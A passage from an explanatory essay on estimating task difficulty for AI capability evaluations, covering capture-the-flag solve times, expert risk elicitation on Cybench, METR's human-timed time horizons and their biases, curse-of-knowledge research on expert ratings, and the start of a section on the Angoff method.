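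AISI's more recent estimate, from February 2026, put the doubling time at 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

### Solve counts and ratings based on the whole field

A solve count uses more of the results than a first solve time, which depends on one team. In Irregular's test of SOLVE, the two figures agreed closely. But raw counts are hard to compare across competitions, since 40 solves suggest an easy challenge among 50 teams and a hard one among 4,000.

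Falling point values have the same weakness and can also lose information. If a challenge starts at 500 points and loses two for each team that solves it, down to a minimum of 100, it ends at 100 points whether 200 teams solve it or 800. The points can also change what teams do, since a challenge that few have solved keeps a high point value and may attract the strongest teams.

Programming competitions have a partial solution. Codeforces, a website that runs them, gives each contestant a rating based on past results. chenmark and yj12 (2016), in *Rating the Difficulty of Codeforces Problems*, used these ratings to place problems on the same scale. A problem's rating is the rating of a contestant who would have an even chance of solving it in a competition. Their worked examples fit a standard formula: if contestant *i* has rating *r*ᵢ, the problem's rating *d* is the number for which

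Σ 1/(1 + 10^((*d* − *r*ᵢ)/400)) = number of solvers.

Suppose ten contestants are all rated 2000. If five solve the problem, its rating is 2000. If seven solve it, the rating is 1852, and if nine do, 1618. If the ten contestants were rated 1600 instead and five solved it, the problem would be rated 1600, because the same solve count came from a weaker field. Codeforces later added its own problem ratings on this scale.

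These ratings share some of the faults of solve counts. Contestants are more likely to attempt the early problems in a set, so a late problem may be rated too high because few people had time for it. chenmark and yj12 also left out contestants who solved nothing, which makes problems look easier than they are. For problems used in both of the site's divisions, the two groups' ratings had a strong linear relationship, but the stronger division's ratings tended to be lower. The two divisions therefore ranked the problems similarly, but a problem's rating depended somewhat on who took part.

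A rating of this kind measures how skilled a person must be to have an even chance of solving a problem, so it suits a safety case that defines attackers by skill. It doesn't give a difficulty margin in hours, because when a problem's rating rises by 400 points, the same person's odds of solving it fall tenfold, but the time needed may rise by much more or less than tenfold.

Newer records may not reflect how people perform without AI. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that in a 2025 competition between humans and AI, an AI agent solved one challenge four minutes before the first human team. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a 24-hour university competition where participants worked with an AI assistant. If testers use such records to estimate difficulty for humans, AI help will make the challenges look easier than they are for people working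 without it.

### From first solve times to estimates of risk

Cybench's solve times have also informed estimates of how much AI could help criminals. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a cybercrime group was to create malware successfully with a language model's help. The experts started from a 25% chance of success without AI. For each of five Cybench challenges, they read a description with the first solve time at the top and assumed that the challenge was the hardest the model could solve.

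The experts worked in two groups. These are the final estimates of the five who assessed every challenge:

| Challenge | First solve time | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
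| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that models of the time raised the chance to 30–35%, and that a model that could solve all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%. Group A thought a model that could solve the hardest challenges would greatly help criminals with limited skills, but Group B thought performance on isolated puzzles is little evidence of ability to do the messier work of building real malware.

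The experts' judgments sometimes differed from the first solve times. On average, they expected no more help from a model that could solve Unbreakable than from one that could only solve Network Tools, although Unbreakable's first solve time was three times as long. One expert considered Unbreakable more tedious than creative, and another worried that its first solve time was a misleading measure of difficulty. A third could not have solved Just Another Pickle Jail within four hours, roughly the time the fastest team took.

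The experts might have answered differently if they had seen typical solve times. If the fastest team was 12 times quicker than the median, Frog WAF would take a typical entrant more than 60 hours. An expert who saw that figure might expect more from a model that could solve the task, though the experts could also judge from the technical description.

The gap between first solve times and typical professionals' times would affect how others can use the results. Suppose a model has a time horizon of four hours, based on how long typical professionals take. Someone might look up four hours in the table, which uses first solve times, and find an average estimate of 48%. But if typical professionals take about 12 times as long as the first solver, four hours of their work corresponds to a first solve time of about 20 minutes, for which the estimates suggest a chance between 27% and 36%. Looking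 up four hours would therefore overstate the risk.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to nine kinds of attack and used Cybench scores as one of two measures of AI ability. Nine experts gave estimates for one of these attacks, and they disagreed more about how much AI would help as the benchmark tasks became harder. For the hardest tasks, the first solve time is also a poor guide to how long ordinary attackers would take, since many attackers might never finish.

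## How is difficulty measured by timing people, and how precise is the result?

Competition records mostly show how fast the best teams are. To find out how long a typical professional takes, testers can hire people, give them the task under controlled conditions and time them. METR does this for software tasks, and Peters adapted its method for his cybersecurity estimate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure and acknowledge several of its faults in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

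### How METR times people

The 2025 version has 170 tasks in three groups. Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) are single steps, such as picking the shell script out of four files, which takes people three seconds. HCAST tasks range from looking up a fact to building working software, and some involve cybersecurity. RE-Bench tasks are open-ended problems in machine learning research.

| Group | Tasks | Length for people | Baseliners | How METR sets the time |
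|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1–30 seconds | METR's own staff | Timer in a purpose-built web app |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Outside professionals | Successful attempts, or an estimate if there are none |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Outside professionals | Fixed at eight hours |

The outside baseliners work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. For HCAST, they work in the same computing environment as the AI agents. METR records their screens and audio so reviewers can check for cheating, and it excludes attempts with problems such as using forbidden AI tools. Baseliners earn bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others.

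METR then discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For *n* times, this is the *n*th root of their product. If three people take 30, 60 and 240 minutes, the geometric mean is about 76 minutes, while the ordinary mean is 110. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because completion times roughly follow a lognormal distribution and it predicts models' performance better.

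RE-Bench instead gives baseliners a fixed eight hours to score as high as they can. A model succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. The eight hours are therefore a time limit, and nobody measured how long people need to reach that score. The baseliners could also use AI tools, which may have raised the score that models must match.

Kwa and colleagues used over 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. They had human baselines for 148 of 169 tasks and estimated the times for the other 21, all in HCAST. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts on the short SWAA tasks but in 286 of 558 on the two longer suites. An appendix gives 286 successes in about 460 attempts for HCAST alone, so the success rate on the longer tasks was between 51% and 62%.

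### From human times to a time horizon

METR uses the human times to calculate each model's time horizon. Kwa and colleagues ran every model about eight times on each task and fitted a logistic curve to the results:

*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the task's human time, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the part inside σ is zero, so *p* is one half.

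With natural logarithms and a *β* of 1, the formula simplifies to *p* = *h*/(*h* + *t*). A model with a 50% horizon of one hour would then have an 80% chance on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon would be a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap, with models' 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. One failure is also weak evidence of inability, because a model that fails a four-hour task once may still succeed on one attempt in five.

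The curve also averages over tasks of similar length on which a model's success rates vary widely. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. A developer who picked a proxy from the tasks GPT-5 always failed could not conclude that it would fail other tasks of the same length.

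METR does not count a job as a long task if it takes a long time only because it is repetitive, such as copying out a long table. It counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work.

### What happens to failed attempts

Kwa and colleagues discarded failures partly because using them would have meant working out how people's chance of success on each task rises with time, which would have required many more attempts. They also thought that many failures came from causes that don't apply to models. Some baseliners lacked the expertise for the task, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. The pay scheme encouraged giving up, because a struggling baseliner could expect to earn more by guessing quickly and moving on to another task.

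But some people fail because the task takes them too long, and discarding their attempts leaves only the faster people's times. The invented example below shows how large this bias can be. In it, completion times follow a lognormal distribution with a log standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier illustration of competitions, and anyone who has not finished after eight hours stops.

| Time the median person needs | Share who finish in eight hours | Geometric mean of successful times | Understated by a factor of |
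|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 98% | 57 minutes | 1.05 |
| 4 hours | 76% | 2 hours 38 minutes | 1.5 |
| 8 hours | 50% | 3 hours 36 minutes | 2.2 |
| 16 hours | 24% | 4 hours 26 minutes | 3.6 |

The tasks stay in the right order, but the differences between them shrink. The 16-hour task appears to take only 1.2 times as long as the eight-hour one, rather than twice as long.

This bias makes an inability claim look stronger than it is. Suppose a model fails the eight-hour task, and an expert correctly estimates that the threat step takes 16 hours. The true difficulty margin is 2, but a developer who used the times from successful attempts would calculate a margin of 4.4.

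Kwa and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They have less confidence in the times for longer tasks, and expect them to be too short, because people often succeeded on fewer than half of their attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to account for failed attempts, which raised models' horizons by 28–47%. That is less than the largest errors in the table, probably because people could finish most of METR's tasks well within the time allowed.

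METR also calculated a time horizon for the baseliners. It paid them for up to eight hours per task, so it expected a horizon of about eight hours, but the result was about 1.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues think the pay scheme made this figure artificially low.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that it is better to compare a model's reliability with human success rates, even if the human data is imperfect, than with a fixed 50% threshold. It proposes defining a model's horizon as the length of the longest tasks on which the model is more reliable than the human baseliners. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

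The two sides disagree mainly about why people failed. If most failures happened because people got bored or wanted easier money, METR is right to ignore them, and comparing models with these baseliners makes the models look better than they are. If most happened because the task was difficult, the measured times for long tasks are too short. METR's recordings could help settle this, since reviewers could separate people who ran out of time or ideas from those who left early.

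The success rate of skilled professionals matters for inability claims that use a 50% threshold. A model that succeeds on 40% of eight-hour tasks falls short of that threshold, but skilled professionals might do no better. If so, a developer could not use the result to show that the model is less capable than a skilled attacker.

### What the clock includes

The time a person takes on a task includes more than the work that makes it hard. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks that took 5–15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR's usual set-up also adds seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt, so METR built a separate app for the SWAA tasks.

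This fixed extra time makes short tasks look more alike than they are. If the instructions take five minutes to read, a task with two minutes of work takes seven minutes in total, and one with eight minutes of work takes 13. The second task involves four times as much work but takes less than twice as long.

Reading time may help explain a result in Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which analysed 26 AI systems on 228 METR tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty did rise steadily across most of the range, but it barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. For the same reason, if a model fails a three-minute proxy and the threat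 step takes 30 minutes, that tenfold difficulty margin offers much less reassurance than one between 30 minutes and five hours.

The measured times also include the time people need to learn an unfamiliar project. METR expects its figures to overestimate how long experts take in their everyday jobs, because its baseliners have much less background information. It recommends interpreting a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a "low-context" worker, a skilled person who is new to the project, such as a new hire or freelancer. On a few jobs from METR's own code repository, contractors took 5–18 times as long as the maintainers.

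Whether this counts as an error depends on the threat. An outsider who breaks into a company's network is also new to it, so a low-context worker's time is a reasonable comparison. But a disgruntled administrator already knows the network. If a developer times someone like that administrator on the threat step and a newcomer on the proxy, the difficulty margin will be too small.

### How precise a few attempts are

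Even without bias, a time from a few attempts is imprecise because people vary. If the log standard deviation is *s*, the geometric mean of *n* independent attempts has a 95% range that extends in each direction by a factor of

*e*^(1.96*s*/√*n*).

For two attempts and an *s* of 1, this factor is 4, so a recorded time of two hours would be compatible with a true typical time from 30 minutes to eight hours.

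The real spread in METR's data seems to be slightly smaller. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying every human time by a factor multiplies the horizon by the same factor, so this implies an *s* of about 0.83.

| Successful attempts | Range if *s* is 0.83 | Range if *s* is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ×/÷ 5.1 | ×/÷ 7.1 |
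| 2 | ×/÷ 3.2 | ×/÷ 4.0 |
| 3 | ×/÷ 2.6 | ×/÷ 3.1 |
| 10 | ×/÷ 1.7 | ×/÷ 1.9 |
| 30 | ×/÷ 1.3 | ×/÷ 1.4 |

Most of METR's longer tasks are probably near the middle of this table. Of the 148 tasks with baselines, 66 are SWAA tasks. The other 82 are the longer tasks, which have 286 successes in total, or about 3.5 each. Hard tasks probably have fewer, because more people fail them.

With three successful attempts at a proxy, a developer therefore can't rule out that an apparent difficulty margin of 3 is due to chance alone. The formula also assumes that the developer knows how much people's completion times vary. Two or three completion times are too few to estimate this variation for the task itself, so the developer must use an estimate from other tasks.

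Sampling errors partly cancel out across a large suite. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals for models' horizons by only 14%. This averaging helps much less when an inability claim depends on two or three key proxies.

More attempts would not remove the bias from discarding failed attempts. A thousand attempts at the 16-hour task in the earlier example would still give a figure of 4 hours 26 minutes, though a very precise one.

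### Where the measurements run out

As models improve, testers need longer tasks to find ones that the models fail, and these longer tasks have the fewest measured times. In January 2026 METR released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number with measured times fell from six to five. METR estimated the times for the other 26.

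Some of these estimates are better supported than others. METR bases them on experts' judgment, the lengths of similar tasks that people completed, and the times of quality-assurance runs, in which someone worked through a task to check it but not under strict baseline conditions. Quality-assurance runs are at least informal measurements, whereas experts' judgment is the kind of rating that measurement is supposed to replace.

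Estimating a task's time from similar tasks also spreads errors. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the suite as about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. If researchers estimate one task's time from another's in the same family, any error in the original time carries over to the estimate, and averaging the two times will not remove it.

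The results for the strongest models are correspondingly uncertain. Time Horizon 1.1 put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under three hours to just over 12. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She points out that the suite has few very long tasks, that the human times for those tasks are more often guesses, and that the best models can already do most tasks in the suite. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

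Even these wide intervals leave out some of the uncertainty, because METR calculates them by repeatedly resampling its tasks and the models' attempts while treating each human time as exact. If its experts had estimated every long task at half its true length, the intervals would not reflect that error.

METR has since added harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news article on the update, that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, but that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. If so, METR now tests models on longer tasks than it has timed people doing.

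AISI also has few human baselines for the six longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite. If a model can do all the shorter tasks, those six are the only ones it can fail, so a claim that it is too weak for longer attacks would depend mainly on estimates of how difficult those six tasks are.

### What baselines cost and what testers should report

Long tasks lack measured times mainly because timing people on them takes so many hours. Almost all of Kwa and colleagues' 2,529 hours went to the two longer suites, since each SWAA attempt takes seconds. Attempts on the longer suites averaged about 4.5 hours, and because so many failed, each successful time took nearly nine hours of work.

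*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that each take 32 hours would require at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, or more than $10,000 per attempt. This excludes the cost of designing the tasks.

If the log standard deviation is 1, two attempts per task would still leave each time estimate uncertain by a factor of four. Reducing the uncertainty to a factor of two would take eight successful attempts per task. At the same rate, those attempts would take 12,800 hours and cost more than four million dollars, and both figures would double if half of all attempts failed.

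The measurements would also soon be out of date. METR's November 2026 update found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, testers would need tasks twice as long, with new baselines, within four months.

Because good baselines are scarce, testers should state how they obtained each time. In METR's suites, "eight hours" can be the geometric mean of several successful attempts, the fixed budget of a RE-Bench task, or a researcher's estimate. Readers need to know which it is before they use the figure in a difficulty margin. For a measured time, they also need to know how many attempts were made, what share succeeded, what the time limit was, how baseliners were paid, and whether baseliners knew the system or could use AI tools.

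Testers should also report how they matched people to tasks. If METR's stronger baseliners attempted the harder tasks, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the easy ones, and the apparent growth rate of horizons could be wrong. ErnestScribbler could not check whether this had happened and asked METR for the data. In every other variation ErnestScribbler tried, the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

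## Why do experts misjudge what less expert people find hard?

When nobody has timed people on a task, someone who already knows how to do it usually estimates its difficulty. That person may be subject to the curse of knowledge, the tendency of people who know something to overestimate how much others know or can do. Raters with this bias underestimate how hard tasks are.

### The earnings experiment

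Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, tested whether people can set aside what they know when they would earn more by doing so. They gave 51 business students reports on eight real companies, with earnings up to 1979, and asked them to forecast each company's 1980 earnings per share. Two months later, other students read the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings included, then traded assets that paid out the first group's average forecast. The traders did best if they could work out what the first group had expected without knowing the 1980 figure.

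The prices mostly settled between the first group's forecast and the actual earnings. Camerer and colleagues describe this with a formula:

estimate = *w* × informed forecast + (1 − *w*) × uninformed forecast.

The weight *w* is 0 if people fully ignore what only they know, and 1 if they assume that everyone knows it. One of the companies, Diamond Shamrock, earned $3.66 per share in 1980. If the first group had forecast $3.46 on average (an invented figure), a trader with a *w* of 0.5 would estimate that forecast at $3.56, halfway between the real forecast and the actual earnings. Students who guessed the first group's forecast without seeing the 1980 earnings showed no such bias, so the extra information misled the others.

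The formula can be adapted to difficulty ratings. Suppose two tasks each take newcomers 60 minutes. The first depends on a trick and takes only 10 minutes for someone who knows it. The second is mostly steady work and takes 50 minutes even for someone who knows the solution. A rater with a *w* of 0.5 would estimate 35 minutes for the first task and 55 for the second, although they are equally hard for newcomers. The bias can therefore change how tasks are ranked as well as their average rating, and it is largest for tasks that depend on an insight.

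### Predicting how others will do on a puzzle

*Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, 2006) tested the effect on tasks of this kind. Fourteen students each had ten minutes to solve a puzzle that required an insight. Six succeeded, and the average time for all 14 was 422 seconds. Another 99 students predicted how long a solver would take. Those who knew the solution predicted 216 seconds on average, and those who didn't predicted 281.

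Both groups predicted times that were too short. The error of the group without the solution was about two-thirds as large as the informed group's, so knowing the solution accounts for about a third of the informed group's error. But the students lost their whole payment if they predicted too long a time, which may have affected their answers. The difference between the groups is therefore better evidence than the size of either group's error.

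In a second experiment, 66 students watched short clips that alternated between two nearly identical pictures. In one clip, a helicopter's shadow disappeared and reappeared. Of the students who had not learned the difference in advance, 20% spotted it. Before learning it, students expected 30% of their classmates to succeed, but they expected 58% when the instructions revealed the difference.

These figures give a rough estimate of *w*. Someone who knows the difference can always see it, which corresponds to a success rate of 100%, while the true rate was 20%. So *w* is (58 − 20)/(100 − 20), or about 0.48. On average, knowing the answer moved students' estimates almost halfway from the true rate to 100%.

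The 13 students who spotted the difference unaided also overestimated how many of their classmates would spot it, guessing 63%. A security expert who solves a challenge before rating it may therefore be as biased as one who reads the solution. Students who had failed to spot the difference guessed 22%, which was almost exactly right. But they may just have assumed that others were like them, in which case they would have guessed too low if the difference had been easy to spot.

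People also didn't realise that the information would hurt their predictions. In the first experiment, 53 students could choose whose predictions would determine their pay, and 33 of them chose someone who knew the solution. In the second, 19 of 66 gave up 50 cents to learn the difference before they made a prediction, and none of them predicted well enough to earn anything. Testers who look for the most knowledgeable person to rate a task could be making the same mistake.

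### Experts, salespeople and teachers

The students in these experiments had learned one fact, whereas an expert has years of practice. In 1999 Pamela Hinds published a study of how well people with different amounts of experience could predict how long novices would take to do basic tasks on a mobile phone, such as saving a voicemail message. Loewenstein and colleagues report that experts' predictions were less accurate than those of people with intermediate experience.

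Popular accounts disagree about whether the experts overestimated or underestimated novices' times. Conversable Economist's *The Curse of Knowledge* (2021), relaying another blog's summary of what appears to be the same study, reports that experienced salespeople's estimates were about twice the time novices actually took. OpenSesame's *Want To Share Your Expertise?*, a guest post on a training company's website, quotes Hinds directly and reports that the more expert people were, the more they underestimated novices' times. The second account is more credible. Loewenstein and colleagues also cite the study as an example of how people who know a product well may overestimate how easily others will learn it.

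If intermediates do predict better, testers who want to know how long a beginner would take might get a better estimate from someone with a year or two of experience than from their most senior specialist. But a phone task takes minutes to learn, and people with intermediate hacking experience may not know enough to judge a hard challenge at all.

Education researchers call a similar failing in teachers the expert blind spot, which Mitchell Nathan and Kenneth Koedinger studied in mathematics teaching. *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2022) cites studies in which teachers of several subjects and age groups overestimated what their students knew. Koedinger recommends using data instead of intuition, according to PBS's *The Science of Smart*. Online courses record every keystroke, so their designers can see where learners struggle, even at points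 an expert would find easy.

### Average error and ranking

In four experiments, Tullis and Feder measured separately how much people overestimate what others know and how well they rank questions by difficulty. They used 40 trivia questions that 100 students had already answered, so they knew what share got each one right. In the first experiment, 131 other students went through all the questions three times, answering each one, seeing the correct answer, and estimating what percentage of students would know it without studying.

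| Round | Questions the students answered correctly | Average overestimate of others | Correlation between estimates and true difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 9 percentage points | 0.55 |
| 2 | 81% | 11 percentage points | 0.51 |
| 3 | 88% | 12 percentage points | 0.49 |

Both measures got only slightly worse as the students learned the answers. Even in the first round, the correlation was far from perfect, although the students were judging people much like themselves.

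The second experiment withheld the answers to half the questions. Students' average overestimate grew only for questions whose answers they saw, which suggests that learning the answers caused the increase. Their ranking got slightly worse for both sets of questions, so repetition alone may have caused the decline. But the evidence for that decline is weak. A standard significance test detected it, while a Bayesian analysis of the same data favoured no decline by about five to one.

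Seeing the answers also helped students rank the questions by difficulty more accurately, even though it led them to overestimate by more how many others would know the answers. A correct answer gives a clue about difficulty, because a reader who has never heard of it can guess that few others have. Tullis and Feder cite Kelley and Jacoby's 1996 study of how people judge anagram difficulty as earlier evidence that people who know an answer expect more others to find it, but can be better at telling easy items from hard ones.

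In the third experiment, students no longer had to answer each question before making an estimate, and neither their average error nor their ranking got worse with repetition. The fourth experiment directly tested the effect of answering first. Its 352 students studied some of the facts up to three times and others not at all. About half answered each question before estimating how others would do, and the rest estimated first. In both groups, the average overestimate rose sharply with study, though somewhat less among those who estimated first. Ranking was nearly the same in both groups, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.47.

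Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that knowing the answer helps people judge the difficulty of some kinds of problems but not others. People who see a surprising trivia answer realize that the question is hard, but the solution to an insight problem seems obvious once they see it. Hacking challenges can involve both kinds of difficulty. A rater who reads that a solution depends on an obscure file format can tell that few people would know it. But if the solution is to notice that two harmless-looking lines of code are dangerous together, a rater who has read it can no longer see how easily others would miss the danger.

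### How knowledge distorts the estimate

Practice makes some steps automatic, so an expert types without noticing the commands that a beginner has to think about. Work that takes little attention may leave little memory of the time it took. Roy and Christenfeld (2007), in *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration*, found that experience with a task had the same effect on people's memory of how long it took as on their predictions of how long it would take. They concluded that people underestimate future durations at least partly because they underestimate past ones. An expert who rates a task by remembering similar work may therefore start from a figure that is already too low.

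Experts can misjudge a task's difficulty even when they remember its steps. According to OpenSesame, Hinds's experts divided the phone tasks into as many steps as beginners did, but could not judge how hard each step would be to learn. Scoring schemes such as Irregular's SOLVE may therefore help raters remember every component of a challenge without making their score for each one more accurate.

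Experts may also mistake fluency, the ease with which an answer comes to mind, for ease of the task. Someone who sees "noreag" next to "orange" can read the solution at once, and may find it hard to imagine how long the anagram would have taken them without it. Tullis and Feder doubt that this explains the decline in ranking, because their students relied less on their own speed and success when judging difficulty for others as they learned the answers. The students seem to have realised that these had become poor guides.

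Tullis and Feder think people ranked questions poorly mainly because they lacked useful information. When people first meet a question, their own struggle with it is a good clue to how others will do. Once they have learned all the answers, every question feels quick, and they have no equally good clue to use instead. On this view, telling experts to ignore their knowledge won't help them rank tasks, because they still won't know which ones beginners find hard. The experiments could not determine what causes the average overestimate.

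Knowing the solution also changes which details seem important. According to the report on Diamond Shamrock, an acquisition had reduced 1979 earnings by about 30 cents per share, and the effect should be smaller in 1980. Earnings per share then rose from $3.37 in 1979 to $3.66 in 1980. Camerer and colleagues point out that the 30 cents stands out only because it explains this result, but a reader who knows the result may think that anyone would have added the 30 cents back. Similarly, a comment in a program's code may look like a strong hint to a rater who knows where the flaw is, even though a solver sees it as one of hundreds of comments.

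In a well-known 1990 experiment, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out the rhythm of a popular song for a listener to identify. The tappers thought the songs would be obvious because they could hear the melody in their heads, but listeners named only 3 of 120, according to the University of Arizona's *Curse of Knowledge*.

All of these mechanisms affect people who write test tasks. Someone who writes a hacking challenge is usually a practised hacker, chose the flaw, and has probably run the attack many times to check that it works. Task writers' ratings are therefore likely to be biased even when they are careful and honest. One result is reference solutions that skip the investigation, which Bercovich warns about.

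This bias affects proxy tasks more than many threat steps, because a proxy's author knows the solution, while an expert estimating how long it would take to break into an unfamiliar network does not know how to get in. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a proxy depends on a trick and takes newcomers 60 minutes, but its author rates it at 35. Another expert correctly estimates that the same people would need 120 minutes for the threat step. The apparent difficulty margin is then 3.4 (120/35), but the true margin is 2 (120/60). If the second expert has carried out many similar attacks, that estimate may also be too low, and the two errors would partly cancel.

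### Which remedies work

Asking people to correct for the bias has mostly failed. Hinds asked experts to remember how they had learned the skill, and gave them a list of problems that beginners commonly have. According to OpenSesame, neither made their predictions more accurate. Tullis and Feder cite other studies in which explicitly warning people about the bias, or telling them to concentrate on the other person's perspective, also had no effect.

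Paying people for accuracy has not reliably helped either. Camerer and colleagues paid for accurate estimates, and the bias remained. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018), in *Time Predictions*, describe a study that paid people up to $4 for accurately predicting their own time on a task. Their predictions were longer and less accurate than those of an unpaid group. If payment also raised difficulty ratings, it would make the inability claim more cautious when experts rated the proxy, but less cautious when they rated the threat step.

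Markets reduced the bias more. In the earnings experiment, people who had traded with others were about half as biased as people who estimated alone, although the difference was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. If trading reduced a rater's *w* from 0.5 to 0.25, the rating for the 60-minute trick task would rise from 35 minutes to about 48. Testers would still underrate the task, and they would need several informed raters for each one.

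The evidence on feedback is mixed. Camerer and colleagues told 13 people the correct answer after each estimate, and these people were as biased as 19 who received no feedback. In a third experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues, students repeatedly chose whether to be paid according to the predictions of someone who knew the difference between the pictures or someone who didn't. Once they started learning how many people had spotted the difference, the share choosing an informed predictor fell from about a third to 19% over four rounds. This suggests that feedback can teach people whose estimates to trust, even if it doesn't quickly improve the estimates.

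Giving people actual times has worked better. Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008), in *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, found in three experiments that people predicted a task's duration more accurately when they knew how long it had taken before. In the third, telling people the average time others had needed also improved their predictions. This fits Tullis and Feder's view that raters lack information, but the study did not test experts' predictions of novices' times. Testers would also need times from real attempts before they could use this remedy.

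### When experts err in the other direction

Greater knowledge can also make a task seem harder. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a study in which 35 software companies bid for the same project. The 17 companies that had joined a preliminary study of the project bid up to 70% more on average than the others, and companies with experience of similar projects bid about 60% more than those without it. Companies that knew less probably failed to foresee some of the work. Bids also depend on pricing strategy, and each company was estimating its own costs, so the study is not a direct test of the curse of knowledge. But it suggests that for long, messy work, an expert may notice difficulties that a less experienced rater would miss.

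An expert's low estimate can also be correct for the expert. In another project, seven software companies submitted bids, and the lowest time estimate was 18% of the median. It came from the most competent company, which finished on time and did good work. If a similarly skilled rater estimated how long a hacking challenge would take them, the estimate might be accurate for them but several times too low for an ordinary practitioner.

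Task length also affects how people estimate time. In *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, Roy and Christenfeld (2008) studied tasks of 1 to 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate the duration of tasks shorter than two minutes and underestimate that of longer ones. If raters make the same errors when they judge other people's times, a very short proxy will seem harder than it is and a longer threat step will seem easier. The true difficulty margin would then be larger than the rated one, which is the safer error. Roy and Christenfeld's earlier study found that people did not underestimate the duration of tasks that were new to them.

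*Underpredicting Learning after Initial Experience with a Product* (Billeter, Kalra and Loewenstein, 2011) reports six experiments in which people who had just tried a new product underestimated how quickly they would learn to use it. They did not realise how soon deliberate steps would become automatic. Replacing expert raters with complete beginners could therefore produce the opposite bias, with tasks rated too hard, especially for a threat step that an attacker has weeks to practise.

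Whether experts seem to overestimate or underestimate difficulty also depends on how testers treat people who fail. In Loewenstein and colleagues' puzzle experiment, eight of the 14 solvers ran out of time at 600 seconds. The other six averaged about 185 seconds. If the average included only those six, as METR's method of leaving out failed attempts would require, the 216 seconds predicted by people who knew the solution would look slightly too long, and the 281 seconds predicted by those who didn't would look much too long. Leaving out the eight who failed would therefore make the informed group appear more accurate and free of the curse of knowledge.

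## How well do expert ratings match measured difficulty in exams and work estimates?

Psychology experiments help explain why experts misjudge difficulty, but most use only a few tasks. Exam boards have much larger records. Since at least the 1950s, researchers have asked experts to rate how hard exam questions are and compared the ratings with candidates' results, sometimes for thousands of candidates. Software companies have similar records of working time, because their staff estimate how long a job will take and later log the hours.

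### The Angoff method

The Angoff method is one of the most widely used ways to set a pass mark from expert judgment. William Angoff introduced it in 1971 in two paragraphs and a footnote, and credited the idea to Ledyard Tucker, according to Peabody (2014), in *Effects of Item-Level Feedback on the Ratings Provided by Judges*. Ricker (2006), in *Setting Cut-Scores*, describes the usual version:

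1. Each judge pictures 100 borderline candidates, who would only just deserve to pass.
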